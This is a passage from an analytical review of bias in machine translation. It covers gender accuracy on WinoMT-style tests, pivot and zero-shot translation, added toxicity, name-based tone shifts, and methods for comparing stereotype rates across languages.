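If ambiguity were the only problem, translating from a language with more gender marking than English should solve it. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* tests this with WinoMTDE, a set of 288 German sentences based on WinoMT. In one, "die Managerin" fires "der Reiniger" because "sie" is angry. The article, noun ending and pronoun all show that the manager is a woman. The tested person is a woman in half of the sentences, and the other person is always of the opposite gender. A subset of 242 sentences, which leaves out roles such as patient and visitor, is split equally into pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences based on German labour statistics.

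The following accuracies exclude the many translations in this study whose gender the software could not determine. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. DeepL did not offer translation from German into Arabic or Hebrew.

| Target language | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN | DeepL | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 78.0% | 72.7% | 83.2% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 99.0% |
| French | 73.0% | 77.8% | 76.2% | 87.0% | 92.5% | 94.9% |
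| Italian | 65.8% | 63.8% | 76.2% | 82.2% | 81.2% | 87.4% |
| Ukrainian | 66.4% | 62.1% | 62.5% | 49.4% | 68.2% | 80.7% |
| Russian | 60.4% | 63.3% | 62.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Arabic | 67.4% | 66.0% | 68.2% | 62.0% | – | 88.9% |
| Hebrew | 72.9% | 77.2% | 69.4% | 52.1% | – | 84.0% |

GPT-4o-mini made almost no errors in Spanish, so explicit marking can be enough for a capable system, but it was not enough for most of the others. Google gave more than a fifth of the people in its readable Spanish translations the wrong gender. When unreadable translations are counted as wrong, as they usually are on WinoMT, its accuracy from German to Spanish was 66.8 per cent, compared with the 70.9 per cent that Sant and colleagues found from English a year earlier. The sentences were different, but three German gender markers do not seem to have given Google a clear advantage over one English pronoun.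 The low Russian scores are weaker evidence of error because Russian speakers often use a masculine job title for a woman.

Men still had the advantage in 39 of the 40 combinations of system and target language. The stereotype gap was positive in 33 and averaged 8.5 points. With only 121 sentences of each type, each gap has a sampling error of about ±12 points, so the average is more reliable than any individual result, including GPT-4o-mini's gap of −15.5 in Russian.

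Tests between French, Italian and English also show that gender marking reduces gender errors but does not eliminate them. In April 2022, DeepL, Google Translate, Microsoft Bing Translator, Reverso and Systran translated 40 short sentences in each of six directions. The sentences were about ten stereotyped jobs, as in "This mechanic is very serious when it comes to her work." The French and Italian versions had two or three gender markers, while the English ones had only the pronoun. Two people who knew all three languages judged the results. The table gives the share of translations with the wrong gender.

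| Source language | Into English | Into French | Into Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 11.5% | 31.0% |
| French | 2.0% | – | 18.0% |
| Italian | 9.0% | 10.0% | – |

The systems made far fewer gender errors when translating into Italian from French than from English, but they still got the gender wrong in almost a fifth of translations from French, even though French and Italian have very similar gender systems. When translating into French, they did hardly any better from Italian than from English. They got 24.8 per cent of the anti-stereotypical sentences wrong, compared with only 2.3 per cent of the pro-stereotypical ones. The error rate was 34.3 per cent for women in stereotypically male jobs and 15.3 per cent for men in stereotypically female ones, and nearly three quarters of the errors about these men involved the word for nurse.

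### Bridge languages and zero-shot translation

A system may also lose information about gender during translation. Many language pairs have few or no translations to train on. One solution is to translate through a bridge, or pivot, language, for example from Italian to English and then to French. The other is zero-shot translation, in which a multilingual model translates directly between two languages that were not paired in its training data. This depends on the model having learned similar internal representations for sentences with the same meaning in different languages.

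When a system translates through a bridge language, it loses any information that the intermediate translation doesn't express. A woman might say in Italian "mi sono sentita isolata" (I felt isolated), with two feminine endings. The English translation doesn't mark her gender, so the system has to choose between the French "isolé" and "isolée" without that information. Using Spanish as the bridge would preserve the gender in "aislada".

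Cabrera and Niehues (2023), in *Gender Lost In Translation*, measured this loss with English, German and Spanish as bridge languages. They trained models on TED talks in ten languages. In each version of the training data, every sentence pair included the bridge language, so no model was trained on French-Italian pairs. They used each method to translate 278 sentences between French and Italian, in both directions. Each source sentence showed the gender of the person in question.

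Accuracy here is the share of gendered words that match the correct reference. A synonym counts as a miss, so an accuracy of 20 per cent does not mean that 80 per cent of the words had the wrong gender. The gender gap is 1 minus the ratio of the lower accuracy to the higher, so 0 means equal treatment. The table shows results for the model that Cabrera and Niehues examined most closely.

| Bridge and method | Women about themselves | Men about themselves | Gap, speaker | Gap, other people |
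|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, two steps | 19.2% | 48.7% | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| English, zero-shot | 20.2% | 48.2% | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| German, two steps | 18.4% | 49.8% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| German, zero-shot | 15.1% | 51.1% | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Spanish, two steps | 29.4% | 45.7% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Spanish, zero-shot | 23.8% | 50.6% | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Using Spanish instead of English as the intermediate language in two-step translation raised accuracy for women speaking about themselves by about ten points but lowered it for men by three points. The improvement for women therefore probably came from preserving their gender rather than from any general benefit of Spanish being closely related to French and Italian.

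As a bridge language, German was no better than English when the sentence was about the speaker, although it marks gender on many more words and Cabrera and Niehues had expected it to help. A likely reason is that German adjectives do not change for gender after a verb, so "ich fühlte mich isoliert" ("I felt isolated") is the same for a woman and a man. A bridge helps when it marks gender in the same places as the source and target. When the sentence was about someone else, such as "my dad", all three bridges could usually express the person's gender, and the gaps were much smaller.

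Zero-shot translation avoids the intermediate sentence but did not reliably preserve gender. It had a smaller gap than two-step translation for people other than the speaker, whichever bridge language was used, but for speakers only when the bridge was English. The bridge language still affected the zero-shot results because it shaped what the model learned. The basic zero-shot model, without changes to make its internal representations less dependent on the language, matched the wrong-gender references as closely as the correct ones. Women spoke about themselves in only 64 sentences, so differences of a few points mean little.

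Translating through English may explain some of the errors from German. According to Prates and colleagues, Google Translate typically went through English when translating between two other languages. If it still did so in the WinoMTDE test, "die Managerin" would have become "the manager", and only the later "she" would have shown that the manager was a woman. Translating that English into Spanish would then have posed the same problem as WinoMT. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* did not test this. Researchers could do so by translating English versions of the same sentences into Spanish and checking whether Google makes the same mistakes.

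## Stereotypes other than gender

Gender is convenient to test because the grammar of languages such as Spanish often forces a translator to specify it. Spanish grammar doesn't force a translator to specify a person's religion, nationality, race, age or health, so a translation normally mentions these only if the English sentence does. A system that associates a nationality with crime could therefore translate many ordinary sentences without revealing that association.

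Bengali pronouns differ in how much respect they express, so a translator's choice of pronoun might vary with a person's age or job. For most other non-gender stereotypes, researchers have to look for less regular signs, such as an insult absent from the source, a changed reference to a group, or a harsher word for one group than for another. Recognising these requires judging meaning, which is harder to automate than reading gender from a grammatical article.

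### Insults that the source does not contain

Added toxicity is offensive language that appears in a translation but not in its source. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2023), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues looked for it in NLLB-200's translations from English into 164 languages. They used the full HolisticBias set, which has 472,991 sentences and nearly 600 descriptors, such as "disabled" in "I am a disabled parent."

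Their method uses a list of offensive words for each language, including profanities, common insults, hate speech and some names for body parts. A translation counts as toxic if it contains a listed word. Only whole words count, so "assistant" is not flagged for containing "ass". None of the English sentences contained a listed word, so the model had added any that appeared in a translation. The researchers left out 36 of the model's 200 languages, mostly because the software could not separate their words reliably.

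The study classed a language's added toxicity as high if more than 0.5 per cent of translations contained a listed word, medium from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, and low below that. Of the 144 languages in its main breakdown, 19 were high, 68 medium and 57 low. Six languages exceeded 2 per cent: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin.

Native speakers checked every match in eight of the target languages.

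| Target language | Level | Translations with a listed word | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | High | 5,264 | 313 (6%) |
| Basque | High | 4,802 | 45 (1%) |
| Spanish | Medium | 1,827 | 0 |
| Western Persian | Medium | 1,192 | 427 (36%) |
| French | Medium | 898 | 1 (0.1%) |
| Catalan | Low | 158 | 0 |
| Chinese, simplified | Low | 49 | 29 (59%) |
| Chinese, traditional | Low | 0 | – |

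Most of the matches were actually offensive, but not necessarily prejudiced. In Catalan, "Hi! I'm a gangly child" became "Hola, sóc un nen malparit", which calls the child a bastard. No familiar stereotype links gangly children with that insult, so the more likely explanation is that the model did not know the rare word "gangly".

Invented words such as "blicket" and "coodle" had the highest rate, at 3.0 per cent, although they can hardly carry a stereotype (a few do resemble slang). Terms for sexual orientation followed at 1.5 per cent, gender and sex at 0.7 per cent, and ability, which includes disability, at 0.4 per cent. Among terms for national origin, "foreign-born" had a high rate, which Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest may reflect xenophobia. But "US-born" and "American-born" also had high rates, so the cause may be difficulty translating "-born".

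In three of the six languages with the most added toxicity, most of the offensive words came from parts of the sentence that are the same for every group, not from the descriptor. In Yoruba and Luo, the majority came from the sentence pattern, almost always from the word "worst" in "I think [group] are the worst". In Southwestern Dinka, more than half came from the noun, such as "grandma" or "kid".

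A few cases look more like prejudice. The model sometimes translated "queer" into Spanish or Catalan as "marica", a slur that is related in meaning but much more offensive. Its translations of "Black" also often contained a listed word.

Costa-jussà and colleagues tried to separate toxicity added by mistranslation from toxicity added by hallucination, meaning content with no basis in the source. They estimated how much the model's choice of each word depended on the source sentence rather than on the translation so far, and treated a word as a probable hallucination if the source contributed less than 40 per cent. By this measure, 45.6 per cent of the toxic words were probably mistranslations and the rest were probably hallucinations. The measure separates the two poorly, since 45.2 per cent of non-toxic words also fell below the threshold. It also cannot identify prejudice, because translating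 "queer" as a slur is a mistranslation whether or not prejudice caused it. The study therefore gives no figure for the share of added toxicity that comes from prejudice.

A further experiment suggests that faulty training data causes much of the problem. The researchers removed sentence pairs in which the two sides had different numbers of listed words, then trained new systems on the remaining data. In Spanish, detected toxicity fell from 2,320 cases to 247, while translation quality hardly changed. Some of the removed pairs may have been prejudiced translations, so this result doesn't rule out prejudice either.

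Tan and colleagues tested NLLB-200 on their larger set of sentences about people, using both word lists and a trained classifier, which can recognise offensive text that contains no listed word. Added toxicity reached 1.7 per cent with the lists and 2.3 per cent with the classifier. Terms for ability led to the most added toxicity in translation from English, and terms for body type led to the most in translation into English.

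More recent rates of added toxicity are lower, but they come from milder sentences. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents Meta's newest translation models, tested four systems in 207 languages with a classifier that compares the toxicity of source and translation. The classifier flagged 1.10 per cent of NLLB-200's translations into English and 0.07 per cent of those out of English. For Gemma 3, a general language model, the rates were 0.25 and 0.06 per cent, and Meta's two new models stayed below 0.7 per cent in both directions. The test sentences were deliberately inoffensive and not designed to mention social groups, and the researchers acknowledge that such sentences may be unlikely to trigger added toxicity. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that newer systems would do better on HolisticBias.

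### Flags for six kinds of bias

Word lists miss translations that misrepresent a group in polite language. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?*, Sayeedi, Alam and colleagues (2025) tried to cover more with Translation Tangles, which tests language models for cultural, sociocultural, gender, racial, religious and social bias. It checks for bias only in translations into English, by comparing each output with a human reference translation.

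The program looks for keywords that appear in only one of the two translations and for names that appear only in the model's translation. The cultural keywords include "tea", "rice" and "Diwali", and the religious ones include "church" and "temple". A person's name counts towards gender bias, a country or city towards sociocultural bias, and a nationality towards cultural, religious or racial bias. The program also measures the cosine similarity between the two translations' vectors. It flags the model's translation only if it has found a keyword or name difference and the similarity is below 0.75.

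This procedure produced 1,902 flags, of which 798 were cultural, 744 sociocultural, 265 gender, 66 racial, 24 religious and 5 social. Gujarati to English had the most, with 220, including 183 for cultural bias. The table compares the six source languages for which Sayeedi and colleagues discuss totals. The BLEU scores are averages of their results for the eight models with at least 7 billion parameters.

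| Source language | Flags | Average BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 220 | 19.5 |
| Kazakh | 177 | 11.4 |
| Finnish | 172 | 22.9 |
| Lithuanian | 171 | 17.0 |
| Chinese | 93 | 26.9 |
| German | 46 | 36.3 |

The languages with the worst translations tend to have the most flags (correlation −0.83, though with only six languages). The procedure makes this likely, because a model that garbles a sentence will often drop a keyword or add a name that isn't in the source, and its output will also differ more from the reference. Gujarati has more flags than its BLEU score would suggest, but that may be because the Gujarati texts mention more of the listed words and nationalities.

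Human checks confirmed only a minority of the flags. Two annotators independently judged each of 1,439 translations, and a third settled disagreements. They found bias in 313 of the 1,145 flagged translations (27 per cent) and in none of the 294 unflagged ones. The 27 per cent figure is probably too high for the flags as a whole, because the sample over-represented cases that a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had already confirmed. The annotators found bias in 35 per cent of those cases and 5 per cent of the other flagged ones. Weighting the two groups by their actual numbers among all the flags gives about 20 per cent.

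Some of the confirmed cases are also debatable. In one, a model translating from Russian wrote "temple" where the reference had "church", and the annotators counted this as religious bias. In another, a translation from Kazakh replaced "Christ" with "Jesus", and the annotators objected that this weakened the religious meaning. Either change could be an ordinary choice of words, and a single example cannot show whether a model treats Christianity differently from other religions.

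Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that a translation can be accurate and still biased, and cite the Gujarati flags as an example. They may be right, but the flags are poor evidence because the program skips any translation that closely matches the reference, so it could miss a faithful translation with one prejudiced word.

### Changes of tone for different names and groups

Comstock, Sharma and Belov (2025) show in *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* that both human and machine translation can shift a text's overall sentiment towards what is usual in the target language. A change of tone alone therefore does not prove prejudice. A better test is to translate the same sentence about different people and check whether the tone changes with the person.

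Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022), in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether changing the person in an English sentence affects how favourable the Chinese translation is. They chose 30 English words that require a choice between a favourable and an unfavourable Chinese translation, much as "doctor" requires a choice of gender in Spanish. "Proud", for example, can become "自豪" (satisfied) or "骄傲" (arrogant). They put each word in a short sentence and changed only the person. One commercial system translated "sensational" with a word meaning "startling" when the speech was James's and one meaning "appalling" when it was Alice's.

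When the sentences contained celebrities' names, the three commercial systems chose the favourable word in 60 to 70 per cent of sentences for the best-treated name and 40 to 47 per cent for the worst-treated. Within each system, the gap was five to nine of the 30 sentences. Comparing the extremes of a long list exaggerates the effect, since some names will score high or low by chance. Women's and men's names had similar average scores, so the example of James and Alice does not represent a general pattern.

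The gap between the best- and worst-treated names probably arose partly because the system learned tone from the contexts in which particular names appeared. When Wang and colleagues trained a system on text in which they had randomly swapped names of the same gender, the gap fell from 40 to 21 points.

The reported results for race and nationality cover one commercial system and eight terms. "Black man" and "Japanese man" received the most unfavourable translations, and "Asian" and "Australian" the most favourable. The contrast between "Japanese man" and "Asian" is hard to explain as a consistent attitude towards a group. Adding "man" or "woman" often changed the score considerably, so the exact phrase mattered as well as the group.

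This is very limited evidence for a claim about stereotypes in translation, because it covers one language pair and 30 sentences, and the systems date from 2022 or earlier. "Jewish" is the only term that can refer to a religion, and none refers to age or disability. HolisticBias includes both, but the toxicity tests look only for offensive language, so they would not detect a system calling an older person "stubborn" and a younger one "determined". The 2026 results for added toxicity do not fill this gap either, because they do not compare the tone of translations about different groups.

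There is better evidence that systems translate some groups' names less accurately. In *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took first names strongly associated with a gender and a racial or ethnic group in New York birth records. They put the names into 16 English sentences and translated them into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and back with Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and OPUS-MT. A name counted as correct only if its spelling was unchanged.

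Compared with names associated with white men, the odds of a correct result were 41 per cent lower for names associated with Black women and 31 per cent lower for those associated with Hispanic women. Ethnicity alone does not explain these differences, because the odds were higher for names associated with Hispanic men than for those associated with white men. Many of the errors were small spelling changes, but others removed the name altogether, as when "Journee is a British poet" came back from Spanish as "Girls are a British poet".

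Sandoval and colleagues suggest that names from some groups are translated less well because they are rarer in the training data, but they did not test this. Some names are also ordinary words. For example, "Miracle is a software engineer" was translated as a sentence about "the miracle". A system can make such mistakes without associating the name with any trait, but the person named still gets a worse translation.

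## Why a difference between two language pairs is hard to interpret

When Amazon Translate translated the GEST sentences, its stereotype rate (f_s) was nearly three times as high in Russian (0.21) as in Ukrainian (0.07). Part of this gap may come from the masculine rate (f_m), which limits how high the stereotype rate can be and was 0.43 in Russian and 0.89 in Ukrainian.

### How the masculine rate limits the stereotype rate

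Both scores come from p_m and p_f, the shares of masculine translations for male and female stereotypes. Since f_m is their average and f_s their difference,

p_m = f_m + f_s / 2

p_f = f_m − f_s / 2

No share can exceed 1, so the first line means that f_s is at most 2 × (1 − f_m). No share can fall below 0, so the second means that f_s is at most 2 × f_m. Together,

f_s ≤ 2 × min(f_m, 1 − f_m)

How often a system uses masculine forms limits its stereotype rate. The rate can be as high as 1 if the system uses them half the time, but it must be 0 if the system always uses them. The table applies this limit to Amazon's results, using the masculine rates that Pikuliak and colleagues give for the 16 stereotypes.

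| | Russian | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| p_m | 0.534 | 0.923 |
| p_f | 0.329 | 0.850 |
| f_m | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| f_s | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Highest possible f_s | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| f_s as a share of that limit | 24% | 32% |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.1 |

The stereotype rate is higher in Ukrainian when expressed as a share of what was possible. This rescaling is an illustration, not an established measure. The reversal could also be due to chance, because the margins of error are roughly 4 points for Russian and 10 for Ukrainian, judging by the published confidence intervals.

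The last row uses odds, the masculine share divided by the feminine share. In Russian, the odds of a masculine translation were 1.15 for male stereotypes and 0.49 for female ones, a ratio of 2.3. The Ukrainian ratio is almost the same. If a stronger masculine default multiplied both Russian odds by 11, p_m would become 0.93 and p_f 0.84, very close to the Ukrainian figures. The default alone could therefore explain most of the difference in f_s, even if the associations between traits and gender in Amazon's translations were equally strong in both languages.

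The right scale depends on the question. Someone reading the translations would see the stereotype affect the choice of gender more often in Russian, and f_s describes that correctly. But f_s is a poor measure of whether the system has learned stronger associations in one language than in the other.

### Missing feminine forms and generic masculines

A translation system may use a masculine form for a woman because the language has no common alternative. The usual Russian word for a doctor of either gender is the masculine "врач". *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* notes that the feminine form "врачиха" sounds rude. *RuBia* (2024), a test of bias in language models in Russian, mentions other feminine forms, such as "doktorka" and "zhenshchina-doktor" (woman doctor). Some feminine job titles are used only in certain circles, such as feminist groups, and some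 people who worked on the dataset did not recognise the ones they saw. *RuBia* nevertheless assumes that an ideal model would assign any feminine form the same probability as the masculine one. By that standard, a model that had learned how most Russians write would count as biased.

The effect on a stereotype gap depends on which jobs lack a feminine form. The 16 Polish roles for which Kocmi and colleagues found none in a dictionary include driver, electrician, firefighter, mechanic and plumber, all jobs that people tend to associate with men. Suppose a system gets the gender right for 90 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women, whatever their job, so that its stereotype gap is 0. If a fifth of the stereotypically male jobs have no feminine form, the system makes everyone in those jobs masculine:

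| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male jobs | 92% | 56% |
| Stereotypically female jobs | 90% | 70% |

Accuracy is now 81 per cent on pro-stereotypical sentences (the average of 92 and 70) and 73 per cent on anti-stereotypical ones (the average of 90 and 56), so the vocabulary has produced a gap of 8 points. If feminine forms were equally scarce for both kinds of job, the scarcity would instead shrink any gap that the system already had.

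Generic masculines are a related problem. Speakers of many languages use masculine forms for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. Murillo and colleagues found this use in 60 per cent of the 363 Spanish sentences in their FLORES+Gender set. A translation system that follows the convention will have a high masculine rate, which limits its stereotype rate. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, generic masculine use can vary with a speaker's language, dialect and political views. Generic masculines should affect GEST less than WinoMT, because GEST identifies gender mostly from verbs and adjectives rather than job titles.

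Accepting every masculine form as generic would also be a mistake. *Man Made Language Models?* (Doyen and Todirascu, 2026) cites psycholinguistic research showing that people do not interpret generic masculines neutrally. Doyen and Todirascu also tested six language models in French and found a bias towards generic masculines in about 28 per cent of responses when the prompt contained no generic masculines, and in 79 per cent when it contained them. The wording of the input can therefore change how much masculine language a model produces, even within one language.

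To check for these effects, researchers can ask native speakers which jobs have no feminine title in normal use, then calculate the scores with and without those jobs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* took the first step for Russian by marking the professions in WinoMT whose masculine title speakers also use for women. A study should apply the same rule for generic masculines to every language.

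### Different sentences in each language

GEST has 3,565 sentences, but the number of translations with an identifiable gender ranged from 2,555 for Google's Belarusian translations to 3,327 for DeepL's Slovak ones. The translators wrote the sentences with Slovak in mind, and some can be translated into Belarusian, Russian or Ukrainian without choosing a gender.

These losses depend on how each target language marks gender. A sentence such as "I like when my hair shines" can count in Slovak but drop out in Russian, where "I like" has no gender. Suppose a female stereotype has 200 sentences and a system translates 100 of them as masculine. If 40 of the 200 show gender only through "I like", and 10 of those 40 are masculine, removing the 40 leaves 90 masculine translations out of 160. The masculine rate rises from 50 to 56 per cent although the system has not changed.

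Amazon's scores come from 2,580 sentences for Russian and 2,777 for Ukrainian. GEST has only 3,565 sentences in total, so the two sets must share at least 1,792. Up to 985 of the Ukrainian sentences, more than a third, may have no counterpart in the Russian results.

The number of sentences also varies by language in other test sets. Kocmi and colleagues kept 3,418 of WinoMT's 3,888 sentences for Czech and 3,136 for Polish. EuroGEST has between 1,120 and 3,360 sentences per language. Rowe and colleagues' translation quality filter removed many sentences in Catalan, Irish and Galician.

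Researchers can correct for this by recalculating every score on the sentences that are readable in all the languages. They can also check the sentences that are readable in only one. If Amazon's masculine rate for the sentences readable only in Ukrainian matches its rate for the shared ones, the lost sentences probably matter little. However, the shared set contains only sentences that require a gender in every language, so it may under-represent some stereotypes.

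### Translation quality and training data

Translation quality differs between target languages, and it can affect the stereotype gap in either direction. The 2020 WMT results suggested that a language with better systems can show a larger gap, but a system good enough to follow the pronoun every time would have no gap.

Two older models show why it is hard to tell whether translation quality explains a difference between language pairs. The table gives their COMET scores on general texts and their gender accuracy on unambiguous WinoMT sentences, from *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*.

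| Target language | OPUS-MT: COMET | OPUS-MT: gender accuracy | M2M-100: COMET | M2M-100: gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.9 | 68.0% | 72.1 | 70.8% |
| French | 83.6 | 64.3% | 73.1 | 61.7% |
| Russian | 79.4 | 48.6% | 58.6 | 48.5% |
| Ukrainian | 70.8 | 45.3% | 52.9 | 47.8% |

OPUS-MT and M2M-100 both translate better into Spanish and French than into Russian and Ukrainian, and they are also more accurate on gender in Spanish and French. In Russian, however, OPUS-MT scores almost 21 points higher than M2M-100 on COMET but has no real advantage in gender accuracy. M2M-100 in French and OPUS-MT in Ukrainian have similar COMET scores, but their gender accuracy differs by 16 points. Something other than general translation quality must account for much of the difference between the languages, perhaps masculine job titles or the software that detects gender in the translations.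 This comparison is rough because the COMET scores come from different texts in each language.

Rowe and colleagues found that language models generally had higher stereotype rates in the languages they officially support than in others, and suggest that a model has to know a language well to reproduce its stereotypes. A low score in a language with little training data may therefore reflect weak knowledge of the language rather than fairness.

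Researchers often have several explanations for a difference and no way to choose between them. Stanovsky and colleagues suggested that systems did well in German because it resembles English, but German also has far more training data than languages such as Ukrainian. Murillo and colleagues found that translations from Basque matched the local workforce less closely in French than in Spanish. They mention two possible reasons, the way French marks gender and the training data for French.

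One way to check the role of translation quality is to compare only sentences that are translated well in both languages. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) did this for a related question, whether ten open language models prefer stereotyped statements less in other languages than in English. The test items were English sentences and their translations into seven languages, and a score of 0.5 meant no preference. The average score was lower than in English for all 70 combinations of model and language. Another language model judged whether each translation preserved the contrast between the stereotyped and unstereotyped versions. The score fell by 0.033 for imperfect translations and by 0.018 for fully faithful ones, so poor translation explained only part of the drop.

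To check the role of training data, researchers would have to train the same kind of model on equal amounts of similar text for each language. Even then, the choice of the other training languages could matter. In the 2020 experiment, adding Russian changed a shared system's gender gap in Spanish by almost 19 points.

### Stereotypes from another country

WinoMT takes its stereotypes from US employment figures, whatever the target language. If some jobs have the opposite stereotype where people speak the target language, a system that has learned the local stereotype will seem less biased than it is. Suppose its true gap is 20 points for every job, but the labels are the wrong way round for 10 per cent of jobs. Those jobs contribute a gap of −20, so the measured gap is

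0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points

If a share w of the labels is reversed in a country, the measured gap is (1 − 2w) times the true gap. If the same share is irrelevant instead, the gap shrinks by half as much.

GEST's European stereotypes may not fit every European country equally well. All five translators who wrote the sentences worked with English and Slovak and were under 40. Using EuroGEST, Rowe and colleagues found a few exceptions to the general pattern, and these recurred in three language models. In Czech, all three models associated childishness, a stereotypically male trait in GEST, more with women. In Slovenian, all three strongly associated weakness with women, although this association was weak or absent in most other languages. These exceptions may reflect local stereotypes, or they may come from the Czech and Slovenian test sentences, which were the same for all three models.

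Kumar's study shows that a lower average can hide a different pattern of preferences. When English sentences were reworded in English, their old and new scores had a correlation of 0.48. After translation, the correlation was only 0.23. In six of the seven other languages, the models still preferred one version of a sentence about as strongly as in English (an average of 0.11 to 0.16 from neutral, compared with 0.12), though often not the version an English speaker would call stereotypical. It is unclear from the data whether the models had learned different stereotypes or the translations had changed what the sentences conveyed.

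Researchers can test whether a difference between two languages depends on the labels by recalculating the translation system's gaps with local labels, such as ratings like those in the Hungarian survey. If the order of the two languages changes, the original difference provides little information about the system.

### Too few languages to separate the causes

With enough languages, researchers could estimate the effect of each cause statistically, but existing studies are far too small. GEST covers nine target languages, and with nine, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. That threshold assumes the languages are independent, but all nine are Slavic and fall into three branches. Separating the effects of grammar, training data, translation quality and culture would mean estimating four or more effects from little more than three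 independent groups.

Adding unrelated languages to the comparison helps only if the possible causes of the difference vary independently. Spanish and French have grammatical gender, abundant training data and high translation quality, so comparing them with a language that has none of these cannot show which one matters. Comparing Russian with Ukrainian is more useful because their grammar is similar, although their training data and speakers' habits differ.

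The effect of grammar may also depend on the system. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compared the adjectives in stories that language models wrote from male and female prompts. With Llama 3.1, the adjectives differed more by prompt gender in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen 3, the two groups of languages had similar results. A study that used only Llama might have concluded that grammatical gender increases stereotyping. The models wrote stories rather than translations, but German's rank also changed between translation systems, which suggests the same risk.

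### What stays the same across languages

These objections apply more to differences in the size of a score than to the ranking of individual stereotypes, which varies much less. In NLLB-200's translations, the rank correlation between the 16 masculine rates in Russian and those in Ukrainian is 0.97. For Amazon it is 0.72, but its Ukrainian rates all lie between 0.76 and 0.97, so small sampling errors can change their order. Amazon's and NLLB-200's Russian rankings have a correlation of 0.92, even though the two systems' masculine rates are very different.

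The pattern extends beyond translation. Pikuliak and colleagues found very similar rankings in language models tested on English and Slavic sentences. Rowe and colleagues found the expected association for 13 of the 16 stereotypes across 30 languages. The tests must be measuring something real, because random errors in reading gender or translating sentences would not keep producing the same order.

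Part of the agreement may still come from the test sentences. All the translations start from the same English text, so if the sentences about beauty happen to contain more words associated with women, the effect will recur across systems and target languages. A stable ranking is good evidence that systems link beauty with women and leadership with men in all these languages, but it cannot show in which language the links are strongest.

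### How to make a defensible comparison

A comparison of two target languages should start with the same source sentences, translated by several systems on known dates. The main scores should use only sentences for which every system's translations show the person's gender in both languages, and the study should report how many sentences this excludes. Native speakers should check a random sample from each language, including translations labelled as having no gender. They can also judge whether a woman would normally use the feminine form and whether the stereotype is familiar where they live.

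The study should report the masculine and stereotype rates together, and compare stereotype rates only where the masculine rates are similar. That rules out Amazon's Russian and Ukrainian results but not those of NLLB-200:

| System | Russian f_m | Russian f_s | Ukrainian f_m | Ukrainian f_s | Difference in f_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

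The differences use the figures before rounding. They need a margin of error, because another set of sentences would give slightly different scores. The published intervals for the 16 stereotypes allow a rough calculation. For Amazon, they imply a stereotype rate of 0.206 ± 0.036 in Russian and 0.073 ± 0.023 in Ukrainian. If the errors in the two languages were independent, the margin for the difference would be

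√(0.036² + 0.023²) = 0.043

Amazon's difference is 0.133, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.09 to 0.18. The same method gives an interval of 0.01 to 0.10 for NLLB-200.

A paired bootstrap would be better, because the same English sentence is likely to have a similar effect in both languages. It works as follows:

1. Take the sentences that are readable in both languages.
2. For each stereotype, draw as many sentences as it contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
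3. Calculate f_s for both languages on the drawn sentences, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

If the errors in the two languages had a correlation of 0.5, Amazon's margin of error would shrink from 0.043 to about 0.032. The interval accounts only for the choice of sentences, not for wrong stereotype labels, missing feminine forms or a different masculine default.

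A second safeguard is to measure how much rewording alone changes the score within one language. Kumar reworded the English test sentences, mostly by translating them into another language and back, and found that this moved a model's average up or down by about 0.008. The average fall in Spanish was similar, at 0.007. An item-by-item comparison with the reworded English estimated the extra fall in Spanish at 0.006, but the interval ran from −0.009 to 0.021, so there may have been none. For a translation test, researchers could reword the English source and translate both versions into the same target language. Finnish would be unsuitable for rewording WinoMT sentences by translating them and back, because the difference between "he" and "she" would be lost.

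Detecting small differences also requires many sentences. With about 360 test items, Kumar's method detected an artificial shift of 0.02 only 19 per cent of the time, and it would need about 850 to detect it reliably. These figures do not apply directly to f_s, but they show why failing to find a difference between two languages is weak evidence that none exists.

The last step is to test whether the difference between the languages depends on the system (a statistical interaction). The simplest way is to subtract one system's difference from the other's. For Amazon and NLLB-200, this gives 0.133 − 0.054 = 0.079, with a rough interval from 0.02 to 0.14. Chance would not easily explain a gap this large, so a single figure for "Russian compared with Ukrainian" would be misleading.

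Much of the disagreement may come from Amazon's unusual masculine rates. On the odds scale, the Russian ratio is 1.1 times the Ukrainian one for Amazon and 1.2 times for NLLB-200, so the two systems roughly agree. NLLB-200 is the fairer comparison because its masculine rates are almost equal in the two languages, and it suggests slightly more stereotyping in Russian. Researchers would have to repeat the calculation on the sentences that are readable in both languages before attributing even that small difference to the language.
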